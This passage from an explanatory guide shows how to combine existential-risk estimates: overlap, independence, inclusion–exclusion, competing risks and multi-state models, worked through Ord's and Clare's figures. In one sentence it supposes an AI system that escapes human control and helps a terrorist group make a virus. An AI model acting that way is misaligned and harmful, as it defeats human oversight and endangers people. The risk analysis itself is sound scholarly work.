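| Somebody invents transformative new weapons | Over 50% | Over 50% |
| Somebody uses them, if they exist | 5% to 30% | 30% to 70% |
| Their use causes an existential catastrophe | 0.1% to 15% | 0.5% to 25% |

Clare considers the other pathways much less likely. A nuclear war would have to cause a severe nuclear winter, and Clare puts the chance of that at perhaps 5% even after a large exchange of weapons. Clare estimates the chance of a permanent world dictatorship after a great-power war at about 1 in 10,000, by multiplying a 1% chance that a totalitarian state takes over the world by a 1% chance that its rule then becomes permanent. Clare counts this rule as permanent only if there is no hope of any future variation in values anywhere in the world. The estimate would be higher under Greaves's looser standard, which tolerates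 a small chance of escape.

Clare puts the risk of existential catastrophe from great-power war by 2100 at 1% to 2%, with more than 99% of that risk coming from future weapons. According to Clare, Ord's estimate is similar, at about a tenth of his one-in-six total risk, or 1.7%. Both figures are personal judgements, so their agreement isn't strong confirmation.

War accounts for only part of the total risk from these weapons, since somebody might use them in peacetime. For example, suppose there is a 60% chance that the weapons are invented. If they are, the chance of use is 50% in a century with a war and 10% in one without. If they are used, the chance of catastrophe is 10% with a war and 5% without. All these values fall within Clare's ranges. The risk is then 3% with a war and 0.3% without one, or about 1.2% on average. If war were impossible, 0.3% would remain, so war accounts for about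 0.9 percentage points. Clare's 1% to 2% appears to include some peacetime risk, in which case the part due to war is lower.

Clare also put the chance that a second disaster destroys a humanity weakened by war at about 1 in 10,000, which would make Brennan's New Zealand scenario very unlikely. Clare cited the researcher Luisa Rodriguez, who considered a disaster that leaves 800,000 survivors in about 80 groups. Even if each group had a 90% chance of dying out, the chance of losing them all would be about 1 in 5,000. This is roughly 90% multiplied by itself 80 times, which assumes that the groups' fates are independent. If the same disease or famine threatened every group, the chance of losing them all could be far higher.

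Aird objected in the comments that Rodriguez had studied only fairly direct routes to extinction and left out second catastrophes. Clare agreed to revise the passage but still expected the period of vulnerability to last only about a century. Aird replied that a lot could happen in that particular century.

Clare's model omits international tension that never leads to war, because Clare was too uncertain about its overall effect. Tension could make countries less willing to cooperate and quicker to build dangerous weapons, but it could also encourage them to develop defences. Several academics disliked the model because it also omits feedback, such as new weapons increasing the tension that led countries to build them. Clare accepted this criticism and expected more research to change some of the estimates by a factor of ten. The model is therefore more useful for showing which assumptions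 matter than for the figure it produces.

### Count the effect of war once

Transformative new weapons could include military AI and engineered pathogens, so Clare's estimate overlaps with those for AI and pandemics. For example, Ord's 1 in 10 for AI should already include futures in which a war leads someone to deploy a dangerous system. Adding Clare's 1–2% to Ord's estimate would count those futures twice.

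The next table uses invented probabilities and assigns each catastrophe to only one row. As before, war has a 20% chance of happening.

| Catastrophe | If there is no war | If there is a war | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 9% | 14% | 10% |
| Engineered pandemic | 2% | 7% | 3% |
| Direct effects of war | 0% | 5% | 1% |
| Total | 11% | 26% | 14% |

Preventing war would lower the total from 14% to 11%, so war contributes three percentage points. One point comes from war's direct effects, and the other two are already included in the averages for AI and pandemics. Adding "war, 3%" to "AI, 10%" and "pandemics, 3%" would therefore give 16%, two points too high.

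An estimator can avoid this in two ways. One is to use the averages for AI and pandemics and add only the direct effects of war (10% + 3% + 1%). The other is to use the no-war figures and add everything that war contributes (9% + 2% + 3%). Both give 14%. Anyone who borrows an estimate for AI needs to find out whether its author averaged over possible wars or assumed a century without war. The same applies to every other risk factor on the list.

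### World government as a security factor and a risk factor

One condition can also make another less likely without ruling it out. A government that controlled the whole world would make war between great powers much less likely, though it might still face a civil war. Jebari and Adler argue that a "world system of governance", anything from a close union of states to a single world state, would reduce most risks of extinction. It would remove much of the competition that leads countries to develop weapons recklessly, and help them cooperate against pandemics, asteroids and climate change. But their paper covers only extinction, so it leaves out the risk that such a system becomes a permanent tyranny.

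The economist Bryan Caplan thinks this could be the greater threat. In Econlib's *What the Future Holds*, he points out that the main totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century did not last long. Nazi Germany lost a war, while the Soviet Union and China became less repressive after Stalin and Mao died. To last, such a regime needs successors who share its founders' beliefs. As long as free countries exist, it must also either let its future leaders learn from them, which may weaken their loyalty, or fall behind. A totalitarian world government would have no free countries to defeat it or set an example. Technology that extended a dictator's life could also postpone the problem of succession.

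Caplan also worries that fear of other catastrophes could bring such a government about. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, explains that he sees fascism and communism as movements that demanded great sacrifices to meet a supposedly grave danger. The threat of engineered pandemics might similarly persuade governments to unite and put everyone under surveillance. World government would then reduce the risk from pandemics but increase the risk of dictatorship.

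In a post for Econlib (2008), Caplan gave a 5% probability that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. *Stable totalitarianism*, a later profile from 80,000 Hours, puts the risk over roughly the next century below 1%. Caplan's 5% is about 0.5% per century if spread evenly over ten centuries, so the two estimates are closer than they look. But the profile is about regimes that last for many millennia or forever, while a regime that met Caplan's standard might fall after a thousand years and leave humanity's potential intact. Ord would call that a dark age rather than an existential catastrophe, so only part of Caplan's 5% belongs in a total for existential risk.

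80,000 Hours replies to Caplan that the world may need strong international institutions to control dangerous technologies, even though a totalitarian group might capture those institutions. It has not decided how to balance the two risks. In the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government*, the law professor Ilya Somin denies that solving the world's problems requires a world government. He adds that people who suffered under one could not escape by moving abroad.

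Another possible reply is that world governance need not concentrate power. Jebari and Adler describe a proposal by the political scientist Daniel Deudney for a global institution that would require several separate authorities to agree before anyone could use the most destructive weapons. This could reduce the risk of war without creating the single government that Caplan fears, although a determined group might still take control of the institution. An estimator should therefore treat a union of states and a centralised world state as different conditions, because they could reduce the risk of war by similar amounts but have very different effects on the risk of dictatorship.

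### A table of relations

An estimator can copy this table to label each important pair. A pair may need more than one label. For example, AI takeover and human takeover are rivals with a common cause.

| Relation | Test | Example | Effect of preventing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | B is equally likely with or without A | A: asteroid; B: supervolcano | B stays the same |
| Logical exclusion | The definitions rule out both at once | A: extinction; B: lasting human dictatorship | B may become likelier |
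| Rivalry | Only one can hold the position | A: AI takeover; B: human takeover | B may become likelier |
| Inhibition | A makes B less likely but still possible | A: world government; B: great-power war | B becomes likelier |
| Causation | B would be less likely if luck alone prevented A | A: war; B: pandemic | B becomes less likely |
| Common cause | A and B occur together, but neither affects the other | A: AI race; B: bioweapons programme | B stays the same |
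| Joint necessity | Catastrophe requires both A and B | A: AI orders a virus; B: laboratory fails to recognise it | This catastrophe does not happen |

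## Combine the separate probabilities into a total

An estimator can work out the lowest and highest totals that the separate probabilities allow without knowing how the risks overlap. Judgements about overlap can then narrow that range. Ord's 2020 estimates make a good worked example because he published a total as well as its parts. The table gives his estimate of the chance that each source will cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. Most of these figures also appear in Aird's (2020) database of existential risk estimates.

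| Source | Ord's estimate | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 10% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.33% |
| Unforeseen risks from human activity | 1 in 30 | 3.33% |
| Other risks from human activity | 1 in 50 | 2% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
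| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.0000001% |
| Sum | | 18.99% |

### The lowest and highest possible totals

The total can't be lower than the largest single risk. If AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is at least 10%. The total also can't be higher than the sum of the risks, because any overlap makes it smaller than the sum. Ord's entries therefore allow any total from 10% to 19.0%.

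The total can be as low as 10% only if the other catastrophes never happen without an AI catastrophe, and as high as 19.0% only if no two catastrophes ever happen in the same future. Neither extreme is likely, but anyone who accepts all of Ord's entries and reports a total outside this range, such as 8% or 25%, has made a mistake.

When the risks are large, the range can be very wide. In *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017) consider three people whose chances of dying are 50%, 25% and 50%. The chance that at least one of them dies is 50% if the deaths overlap as much as possible, and 100% if they overlap as little as possible. The upper limit is the sum of the chances or 100%, whichever is lower, and here the sum is 125%. The same calculation applies to catastrophes.

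### Independent risks and exclusive risks

If the risks are independent, it is easiest to start with the chance that none of them happens. Humanity has a 90% chance of avoiding an AI catastrophe, a 96.7% chance of avoiding an engineered pandemic that destroys its potential, and so on down the list. Multiplying these chances gives the probability of avoiding every catastrophe, and subtracting the result from 1 gives the total risk:

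P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Here p₁ is the probability of the first catastrophe, p₂ the second, and so on. A shorter form of the formula is 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ), where ∏ means "multiply all of these together". For Ord's four largest entries, the chance of avoiding all four is 0.9 × 0.967 × 0.967 × 0.98, or about 82.4%, so the risk is 17.6%. Including the seven smaller entries raises the risk to 17.8%.

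If the catastrophes exclude each other, the total is simply the sum, 19.0%.

| Assumption about Ord's entries | Total |
|---|---|
| The other catastrophes happen only alongside an AI catastrophe | 10.0% |
| All the catastrophes are independent | 17.8% |
| No two catastrophes can both happen | 19.0% |

Assuming that Ord's catastrophes are independent gives a total of 17.8%, which is close to the top of the possible range. If they are not independent, the true total could be up to about 8 percentage points lower but only about 1 point higher.

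The choice between the sum and the independence formula depends partly on what each entry means. The AI entry might be the chance that AI is what destroys humanity's potential, with the other entries defined the same way. Because humanity can lose its potential only once, the entries would then exclude each other and the sum would be correct. But the AI entry might instead be the chance that AI would destroy that potential if nothing else did so first. Other catastrophes would then prevent some of the AI catastrophes, so the sum would be too high and the independence formula would be a better approximation.

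Ord's own total, one in six or 16.7%, is lower than both results. This could be because Ord expects catastrophes to occur together more often than independence would imply, or because he rounded his total. Any total between about 15.4% and 18.2% rounds to one in six, including the independent total of 17.8%, while the sum of 19.0% would round to one in five. Ord also rounded the individual entries, so readers can't tell from the published figures how much overlap he had in mind.

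### Uncertainty about the entries matters more

*Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's warning, from a caption, that each entry "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". The AI entry could then be anything from 3.3% to 30%. Varying that entry alone would put the total between 11.8% and 36.1% if the risks are independent, while varying the overlap as far as possible, with Ord's entries unchanged, only puts the total between 10% and 19%. The next table shows the totals if every entry is wrong by a factor of three in the same direction.

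| Method | Entries a third as large | Ord's entries | Entries three times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible total | 3.3% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Independent total | 6.2% | 17.8% | 47.2% |
| Sum | 6.3% | 19.0% | 57.0% |

One person made all eleven estimates, so if that person is generally too pessimistic or too optimistic, all eleven could easily be wrong in the same direction. The table also shows that the choice of formula matters more when the risks are larger. The sum and the independent total differ by 0.1 points in the left column and by almost 10 points in the right one.

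A factor of three may still be too narrow. Aird thinks it can be reasonable to be unsure of an existential risk's order of magnitude even after years of research. A commenter on Aird's post noted that rounding to the nearest power of ten alone can change a figure by a factor of up to about 3.2 (the square root of ten). In 2024, Ord confirmed that he had rounded his main estimates, usually to the nearest factor of ten. If the "factor of 3" only describes this rounding, it leaves out Ord's uncertainty about the unrounded figures.

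People also disagree with one another by far more than a factor of three. Of the other 2020 estimates Aird records for existential catastrophe caused by AI, the highest is a thousand times the lowest. James Fodor, a critic of Ord's book, gave 0.05%, and the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gave 50%. Replacing Ord's 10% with Fodor's figure lowers the independent total to 8.8%, and using Shlegeris's raises it to 54%. Fodor's estimate is not fully comparable because it leaves out some pathways, such as the misuse of AI. But even if his figure were much higher, the disagreement would still be far larger than any difference caused by the choice of formula.

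*A Critique of The Precipice* praises Ord's treatment of how risks combine as very solid mathematically. It doubts the probabilities used, which it interprets as plausibility judgements informed by intuition, general knowledge and expert opinion. Its four writers knew of no evidence that forecasts are useful more than about five years ahead, and Ord's cover a hundred years. They could not agree on whether unreliable numbers are better than none. For anyone who does use such numbers, the AI estimate deserves more time than the choice between 17.8% and 19.0%.

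### Ord's later revisions

Ord has not published a new table. In his talk of February 2024, he repeated the main estimates from the book and said that none of the risks had moved very far. He thought that the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen. He saw many changes in the risks from pandemics and AI, but no clear overall direction. For example, he thought that competition between the largest technology companies had raised the risk from AI and that greater attention from governments had lowered it.

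The two changes whose direction Ord gave hardly affect the total. Even if he had tripled his estimate for nuclear war and cut the one for climate change to zero, the sum would have risen by only 0.1 percentage points. Raising the AI estimate from 10% to 11% would have added 1 point.

In the book, Ord called the case for existential risk from AI the most speculative of those for the major risks. By November 2025 he considered it "certainly less speculative now", as he said in the podcast episode *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025). He also thought AI posed the most risk of any source at the moment, though he allowed that progress might stall or that AI might be fairly easy to align with human goals. We can't infer from this whether Ord would now raise the 1 in 10, because stronger evidence for a risk can make an estimate more secure without making it higher.

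### Overlap and missing reinforcement

People disagree about whether a total is too low because the risks reinforce each other or too high because they overlap. Either could be right, depending on what the separate estimates already include.

An example with invented figures shows both effects. There is a 20% chance that the world becomes generally dangerous, with hostile great powers and little cooperation on safety. In that world, an AI catastrophe and an engineered pandemic each have a 40% chance. In an ordinary world, each has a 2.5% chance. Within each world, the two risks are independent.

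| World | Chance of this world | Chance of each catastrophe | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 20% | 40% | 64% |
| Ordinary | 80% | 2.5% | 4.94% |
| Average over both | | 10% | 16.75% |

Each risk has a marginal probability of 10%, made up of 8 percentage points from the bad world and 2 from the ordinary one. An estimator who knew only these two marginal probabilities and assumed independence would get a total of 19%. The correct total is 16.75%, because the catastrophes are concentrated in the bad world and so happen together more often, in 3.25% of futures instead of the 1% expected under independence. With the marginal probabilities fixed, more futures with both catastrophes means more futures with neither.

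Another estimator might picture only an ordinary world and give 2.5% for each risk, for a total of 4.94%. Including the possibility of a bad world, where both risks would be much greater, raises each marginal probability to 10% and the total to 16.75%.

Both estimators ignored the same common cause, but one total was 2.25 points too high and the other was almost 12 points too low. If the second estimator learned that the risks were correlated and subtracted something for overlap, their total would be even further off.

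The error from assuming independence grows with the number of risks. If five risks behaved like the two in the table, the independence formula would give 41.0%, while the correct total would be 28.0%. The formula could therefore give a total that is much too high for a long list of risks that all depend on the quality of government or relations between great powers, even if every probability on the list is correct.

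### When reinforcement raises the total

Reinforcement raises the total only if it acts before an existential catastrophe has happened. Another way of writing the rule for two events makes this clear:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(not A) × P(B | not A)

The formula does not include P(B | A), the chance of B once A has happened. If A is itself an existential catastrophe, every future with A already counts towards the total, whether or not A goes on to cause B. For example, an AI that has permanently taken control might later release a deadly virus. That possibility raises the marginal probability of the virus but not the total.

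Things are different when A is only a risk factor. In the earlier example, an estimator who left out war put the risk of permanent dictatorship at 5% instead of 10%. The early stages of one catastrophe can also raise the risk of another. An AI system that has escaped human control but has not yet taken power might help a terrorist group make a virus, which could cause a catastrophe that would not otherwise have happened.

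It is therefore important to find out whether an estimate includes the risk from a bad world. One way is to ask its author for three numbers: the chance of a bad world, the risk in that world and the risk in an ordinary one. If the answers are 20%, 40% and 2.5%, the total risk is 10%. An author who first estimated 10% had included the bad world, while one who estimated 2.5% had left it out. An author who estimated 5% had probably considered the bad world but given it too little weight.

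Estimates from specialists may be especially likely to leave out reinforcement. Wiener (2020), in *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World*, observes that people who assess risks tend to study one hazard at a time, although real hazards often interact. For example, a tsunami can damage a nuclear power station. Wiener adds that hazards can offset as well as strengthen each other, so their joint effect may differ from the sum of their separate effects. A nuclear war might destroy the factories that make AI chips, which would delay dangerous AI. An estimator who adds the missing interactions should therefore look for those that lower the total as well as those that raise it.

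Ord's estimates seem to include at least some reinforcement. He puts the direct risk from climate change at 0.1%. But when an interviewer asked how much the total risk would fall if climate change were not an issue this century, Ord guessed between 0.1 and 1 percentage points, according to Aird's reading of the remark. At the upper end of that range, most of the reduction would have to come from lower risks of other catastrophes, for example because international tensions would be lower. Ord's estimates for those catastrophes must then already include some of the danger that climate change adds, so adding a further 1% to his table for the indirect effects of climate change would count that danger twice.

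### Correlation coefficients

Estimators sometimes describe dependence with a correlation coefficient, written ρ. It is positive if two events tend to happen together, negative if they tend not to, and zero if they are independent. Bernard and colleagues give a formula for turning it into a joint probability:

P(A and B) = P(A)P(B) + ρ × √[P(A)(1 − P(A))] × √[P(B)(1 − P(B))]

In the example of the bad world, ρ is 0.25. The formula gives 1% + 0.25 × 30% × 30%, or 3.25%, the same joint probability as before.

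Correlation coefficients for unlikely events are easy to misread. A coefficient (ρ) can range from −1 to 1, but Bernard and colleagues show that two events can reach both limits only if each has a probability of 50%. For Ord's estimates of AI and engineered pandemics, ρ can only be between about −0.06 and 0.56. A coefficient of −0.06, which would normally suggest that two events are almost unrelated, would here mean that the two catastrophes can never both happen.

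Asking people for a conditional probability is safer than asking for a correlation coefficient, because they could easily guess a coefficient that is impossible for two events with the given probabilities. Suppose AI has a 10% chance of destroying humanity's potential, and someone says that an engineered pandemic would have a 20% chance of doing so in futures where AI also does. The joint probability is then 10% × 20%, or 2%.

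### Three or more risks

The rule for two events extends to three, and mathematicians call the general method inclusion–exclusion:

P(A or B or C) = P(A) + P(B) + P(C) − P(A and B) − P(A and C) − P(B and C) + P(A and B and C)

Adding the three single probabilities counts a future with all three catastrophes three times. Subtracting the pair probabilities removes it three times, so the last term adds it back once.

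Because of that last term, pairwise correlations are not enough to determine the total. For example, three risks might each have a probability of 10%, with each pair happening together in 5% of futures. The total is then 30% minus 15%, plus the chance that all three happen, which could be anything from 0% to 5%. If exactly two happen whenever any do, the total is 15%. If they always happen either alone or all together, the total is 20%. The individual probabilities and pairwise correlations are the same in both cases.

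The independence formula can give the wrong total even when every pair of risks is independent. Bernard and colleagues construct a case with three risks of 50% in which no two are correlated. The formula gives a total of 87.5%, but the correct answer is 75%, because either exactly two of the events happen or none do. If we keep each risk at 50% but arrange them so that either exactly one event happens or all three do, the total rises to 100%, and still no two risks are correlated.

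The possible error is much smaller when the risks are smaller. If three risks are 10% each and every pair is independent, the total must be between 27% and 28%. For large groups of risks, the error is a concern mainly when the risks are large or strongly connected.

For Ord's eleven entries, the full inclusion–exclusion formula has 2,047 terms, including 55 for pairs and 165 for groups of three, which is too many for anyone to estimate separately. If the risks are independent, subtracting the pairs reduces the sum by 1.17 percentage points and the larger groups together add back only 0.03, which gives the same 17.8% as before. Strong dependence could make the larger groups far more important. An estimator who stops after subtracting the pairs will never overstate the true total, whatever the dependence, but the result may be too low to be useful. In the example of five risks that share a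 bad world, subtracting all ten pairs from the sum leaves 17.5%, well below the correct 28.0%.

A common-cause model of the five risks needs only eleven estimates: the chance of a bad world, and each risk's probability in a bad world and in a good one. These determine all 31 terms of the inclusion–exclusion formula if the risks are independent within each world. That assumption may be wrong, but discussing whether two risks would still be connected in a peaceful, well-governed world is easier than guessing the probability that four particular catastrophes all happen.

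### When overlap is too small to matter

*Shortcuts With Chained Probabilities* explains why people can usually just add small risks. If something has probability p, the chance that it happens at least once in two independent tries is 2p − p², while simple addition gives 2p. When p is 1%, the exact answer is 1.99% and addition gives 2%. When p is 50%, the exact answer is 75% and addition gives 100%. People who measure everyday dangers in micromorts, each a one-in-a-million chance of death, add them because the error is much smaller than the uncertainty in the measurements.

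The shortcut of adding small probabilities depends on the risks being independent, since two small risks can also overlap completely. If two catastrophes each have a probability of 0.1% and neither ever happens without the other, the total probability is 0.1%. The sum is 0.2%, which is twice the correct total but only 0.1 percentage points too high. For any two risks, the sum can never exceed the correct total by more than the smaller of the two probabilities.

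This shows which overlaps in Ord's table are worth studying. The seven smallest entries add up to about 0.32%, so their overlaps with one another or with the larger risks can't change the total by more than about a third of a percentage point. An estimator can add them without correcting for overlap. But a small risk can change the total by more than its own entry if it makes larger risks more likely and their estimates left that effect out. For example, nuclear war has a small entry, but if the estimates for AI and pandemics had assumed a peaceful century, including the effects of war could raise both.

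The four largest entries form six pairs. Three of these include the "unforeseen" risks, and nobody can say much about how an unknown danger would be connected to a known one. The other three are AI with engineered pandemics, AI with the "other" risks from human activity, and engineered pandemics with those "other" risks. The overlap between AI and engineered pandemics could reduce the total by at most 3.3 points, and each of the other two overlaps by at most 2. AI and engineered pandemics are therefore the pair to discuss if the estimator has little time.

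## Account for which catastrophe comes first

If an engineered pandemic kills everyone in 2050, AI cannot kill everyone in 2070. Sources of extinction are therefore competing risks, even when their causes are unrelated. The chance that AI causes extinction before anything else does is lower than the chance that it would cause extinction if there were no other dangers. Ord's 10% estimate for AI could be either of these probabilities.

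### Bernoulli's question about smallpox

Statisticians call this the problem of competing risks, and they developed the theory to study causes of death. *On the Mathematics of Competing Risks* (Birnbaum, 1979) traces it to the eighteenth-century mathematician Daniel Bernoulli, who asked how many more people would reach each age if nobody died of smallpox. This was hard to answer because nobody could observe how long smallpox victims would otherwise have lived.

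Bernoulli assumed that each year smallpox infected one in eight of the people who had not yet had it, and killed one in eight of those it infected. He also assumed that people saved from smallpox would die of other causes at the same rate as everyone else. He calculated that smallpox killed about 96 of every 1,300 newborns before the age of 20. But eliminating the disease would raise the number alive at 20 by only about 80, from 598 to 678, because the other 16 would have died of something else by then.

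The "crude" risk of smallpox is the proportion of people who die of it while other diseases are also killing people, and the "net" risk is the proportion who would die of it if it were the only cause of death. *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings* (Young, Stensrud and colleagues, 2018) defines crude risk as the risk when competing events are not eliminated, and net risk as the risk when they are. For existential catastrophes, we can call these the chance of striking first and the chance of striking alone.

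### Hazard rates and the formula for striking first

A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If extinction has a constant hazard rate of 2% a year, humanity has about a 2% chance of dying out in any year it reaches. The chance of surviving for T years at a constant hazard rate h is e^(−hT), where e is about 2.718. At 2% a year for 50 years, this is e^(−1), or 36.8%.

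When there are two sources of risk, their hazard rates add. *Understanding competing risks* (Allignol, Schumacher and colleagues, 2011) describes a two-step process in which the sum of the hazards determines when the first event happens, and their relative sizes determine how likely each event is to be the first. If AI has a hazard rate of 2% and engineered pandemics 1%, there is a two-thirds chance that AI is the cause when extinction occurs.

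The formula for the chance that an AI catastrophe comes first follows from this. Let h₁ be the hazard rate for AI catastrophes and h₂ the rate for pandemics.

1. The chance that humanity is still alive at time t is e^(−(h₁+h₂)t).
2. The chance that AI then causes extinction within a very short time dt is h₁ × dt.
3. Multiplying these gives the chance that AI strikes first at that moment. Adding up the results for every moment from now until time T gives

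P(AI strikes first) = h₁/(h₁ + h₂) × (1 − e^(−(h₁+h₂)T))

The part in brackets is the total risk, and the fraction is AI's share of it. With these invented hazard rates and a period of 50 years, the results are:

| | AI | Engineered pandemic | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of striking first | 51.8% | 25.9% | 77.7% |
| Chance of striking alone | 63.2% | 39.3% | 102.5% |

Only one source can strike first, so the chances of each striking first add up to the total risk, 77.7%. The chances of each striking if it were the only source add up to more than 100%, which is impossible for a probability. The formula for independent risks combines these correctly and also gives 77.7% (1 − 0.368 × 0.607).

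Removing AI from the example would leave a risk of 39.3%, so the total would fall by 38.3 points, not the full 51.8. The other 13.5 points are futures in which a pandemic would still kill everyone later in the same 50 years. Similarly, other diseases would have killed some of the children Bernoulli imagined saving from smallpox.

The difference is much smaller when the risks are small. In *existential risk modelling with continuous time markov*, Ismam reads each of Ord's estimates as the chance that a catastrophe would strike if it were the only risk, and converts these chances to hazard rates. If all those rates were constant, Ord's 10% for AI would become a 9.6% chance of striking first. Ismam instead assumes, for illustration, that the hazard from nuclear war peaks in about 20 years and that the hazard from climate change doubles every ten years. Ord gives both a 0.1% chance, but in this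 model nuclear war strikes first in 0.095% of futures and climate change in 0.088%. The figure for climate change is lower because most of its risk comes late in the century, when something else is more likely to have struck already.

### One-off dangers and uncertain rates

*Survivorship curves and existential risk* distinguishes "state risks", such as the continuing risk from asteroids, from "transition risks", which are concentrated around a single event. The arrival of superhuman AI might be a transition risk.

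Suppose the 50-year example also includes a transition with a 10% chance of causing extinction. The total rises from 77.7% to 79.9%, whenever in the 50 years the transition comes. But the transition causes extinction in 10% of futures if it comes at the start and in only 2.2% if it comes at the end, because humanity has usually died out by then. Two forecasters who agree on the total and on the danger of the transition could therefore still attribute very different shares of the total to it, because they expect it at different dates. The date also affects the total if the transition changes later hazards. For example, if superhuman AI would make pandemics easier to prevent, an early transition would be better than an equally dangerous late one.

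Uncertainty about a hazard rate also matters. A commenter on Ismam's post objected that Ord's estimates already include such uncertainty, and that ignoring it makes risk accumulate too quickly. For example, someone might think the hazard from AI is equally likely to be 4% a year or zero. The average is 2%, but the chance of an AI catastrophe within 50 years is 43%, compared with 63% if the rate were certainly 2%. Surviving those 50 years would be evidence for the lower rate, reducing the probability of the 4% rate from 50% to about 12%. It is therefore a mistake to turn a forecaster's estimate for one century into a fixed rate and apply it to the next ten centuries.

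### Tsiatis's theorem

Medical researchers can count thousands of deaths by cause and date, so they can measure fairly accurately how likely each cause is to come first. But *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks* (Tsiatis, 1975) proved that even perfect data of this kind cannot show whether the causes are independent. Some model with independent causes will always fit the data exactly, and so will infinitely many models with dependent causes. If doctors could cure heart disease, the people they saved might be frail and soon die of pneumonia, or they might be as healthy as anyone else. The existing death records could be identical either way.

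Wrongly assuming independence can cause large errors. In one of Tsiatis's examples, individuals who would survive one cause of death for a long time would tend to die quickly from the other. If only the first cause existed, 36.8% would survive to age 10 (in arbitrary units). Someone who had perfect data on deaths from both causes but assumed independence would calculate 13.5%.

The data do set limits. We can calculate them for the 50-year example using inequalities that Arthur Peterson published in 1975, as reported by Birnbaum. Suppose we knew only that AI strikes first in 51.8% of futures and a pandemic in 25.9%. The risk from pandemics without AI could then be anywhere from 25.9%, if none of the futures where AI struck first would otherwise have had a pandemic within the period, to 77.7%, if all of them would have. The 39.3% in the table is correct only if the two sources are independent.

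We don't even have the data that Tsiatis supposed, because no existential catastrophe has happened. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) gives conditions under which extra information about each individual, such as age or treatment, can be used to identify the dependence between risks. For existential risks, the equivalent would be records of many civilisations living under different conditions. Anyone who assumes that AI and pandemic risks are independent therefore has to defend this by arguing about their causes. Tsiatis similarly thought that a realistic analysis in medicine would need a closer study of the biology.

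An estimator can still calculate the total risk without assuming that the sources are independent. The estimator can ask, "If humanity's potential is intact in 2050, what is the chance that AI is the first thing to destroy it in the following ten years?" This is better than asking when AI would have killed everyone if a pandemic had not done so first, because that event never happens. Answers for every source and every decade determine the total risk and each source's chance of coming first, however the sources are related. They do not determine how much the total would fall if somebody removed one of the sources.

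### Dictatorship, collapse and recovery

Extinction ends the sequence of events, but other catastrophes may not. A dictatorship can fall, or its subjects can die out, and humanity can recover from a collapse. Statisticians call two risks "semi-competing" when one event prevents the other but not vice versa. *Competing risks data in clinical oncology* gives the example of death and serious infection after cancer treatment. A patient who dies can't catch an infection later, but an infected patient can still die. Extinction likewise prevents a later dictatorship, but humanity can still go extinct after a dictatorship takes power.

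Models with several states can record such sequences. Birnbaum credits Fix and Neyman with an early example from 1951, in which people could fall ill, recover or die. The table below applies the idea to civilisation, with invented probabilities. Each row shows where humanity might be a century later.

| State now | Free | Removable dictatorship | Recoverable collapse | Locked-in dictatorship | Extinct |
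|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 85% | 10% | 4% | 0% | 1% |
| Removable dictatorship | 50% | 30% | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| Recoverable collapse | 60% | 10% | 20% | 0% | 10% |

If humanity is free today, the risk of existential catastrophe in the first century is 1%, all of it from extinction. To find the probabilities after two centuries, we multiply the probabilities along each route and add the routes that end in the same state. The route from freedom through removable dictatorship to lock-in has a probability of 10% × 10%, or 1%. Adding the 2.75% probability of extinction gives a total risk of 3.75% over two centuries. About half of this (1.9 percentage points) comes from routes through a removable dictatorship or a recoverable collapse.

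Ignoring these two states would give a total of 2.0%. Counting both as existential catastrophes would give 27.8%, even though humanity often recovers from them. If a locked-in dictatorship later dies out, the model can include the move from lock-in to extinction without raising the total.

Simple models of this kind assume that the next step depends only on the present state. In the table, a dictatorship that has ruled for 200 years is as likely to fall as a new one, which may be wrong if rulers entrench themselves over time. Splitting the dictatorship state into "new dictatorship" and "established dictatorship" would help, because each could then have its own probability of falling.

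*Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* uses a similar method for repeated collapses. One version includes the number of past collapses in the state, because each civilisation may use up coal, phosphorus and other resources that the next one needs. In *an improved simple model of recurrent catastrophes*, Arepo (2023) separates the present dangerous period from any later ones, whose inhabitants would have few fossil fuels left but at least one disaster to learn from. Neither model has a state for dictatorship, so an estimator worried about lock-in would have to add one.

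Recovery can also change which danger is most likely to cause the next collapse. Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, simulate ten possible futures over 1,000 years. Civilisation collapses when it runs out of resources or when an outside hazard strikes, whichever comes first. In their authoritarian scenario, the initial resources last about 333 years and the hazard rate is 0.3% a year, so the chance that the hazard causes the first collapse is about 63%. After a recovery, civilisation has only 15% of its original resources, enough for 50 years, so the chance that the hazard causes the next collapse falls to about 14%. Blanco and colleagues chose these values to fit the scenario and did not measure them. Every collapse in their model ends in recovery, so the model can't be used to estimate the risk of a permanent one.

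Recovery might take far longer than the period an estimate covers. *How long until recovery after collapse?* describes a study by Wand and Hoyer of 23 historical regions, which typically took about 2,500 years to go from early farming to a complex society. Survivors of a modern collapse might rebuild faster because they would inherit some knowledge, or more slowly because the easily mined fuels would be gone. Either way, the outcome of a collapse in 2090 would probably still be unknown in 2100, and the estimator would have to judge whether recovery was still possible then.

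Over very long periods, the choice of model can affect the estimate more than the evidence does. Sepulveda-Jimenez compared three types of model for the chance that civilisation collapses beyond recovery within 1,000 years. One allows for a temporary period of high danger, another has several states, and in the third the hazard depends on how technology and governance develop. The median estimates ranged from about 1% to 49%, and almost all of the spread came from the models' structure.

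## Build a model when pathways share steps and causes

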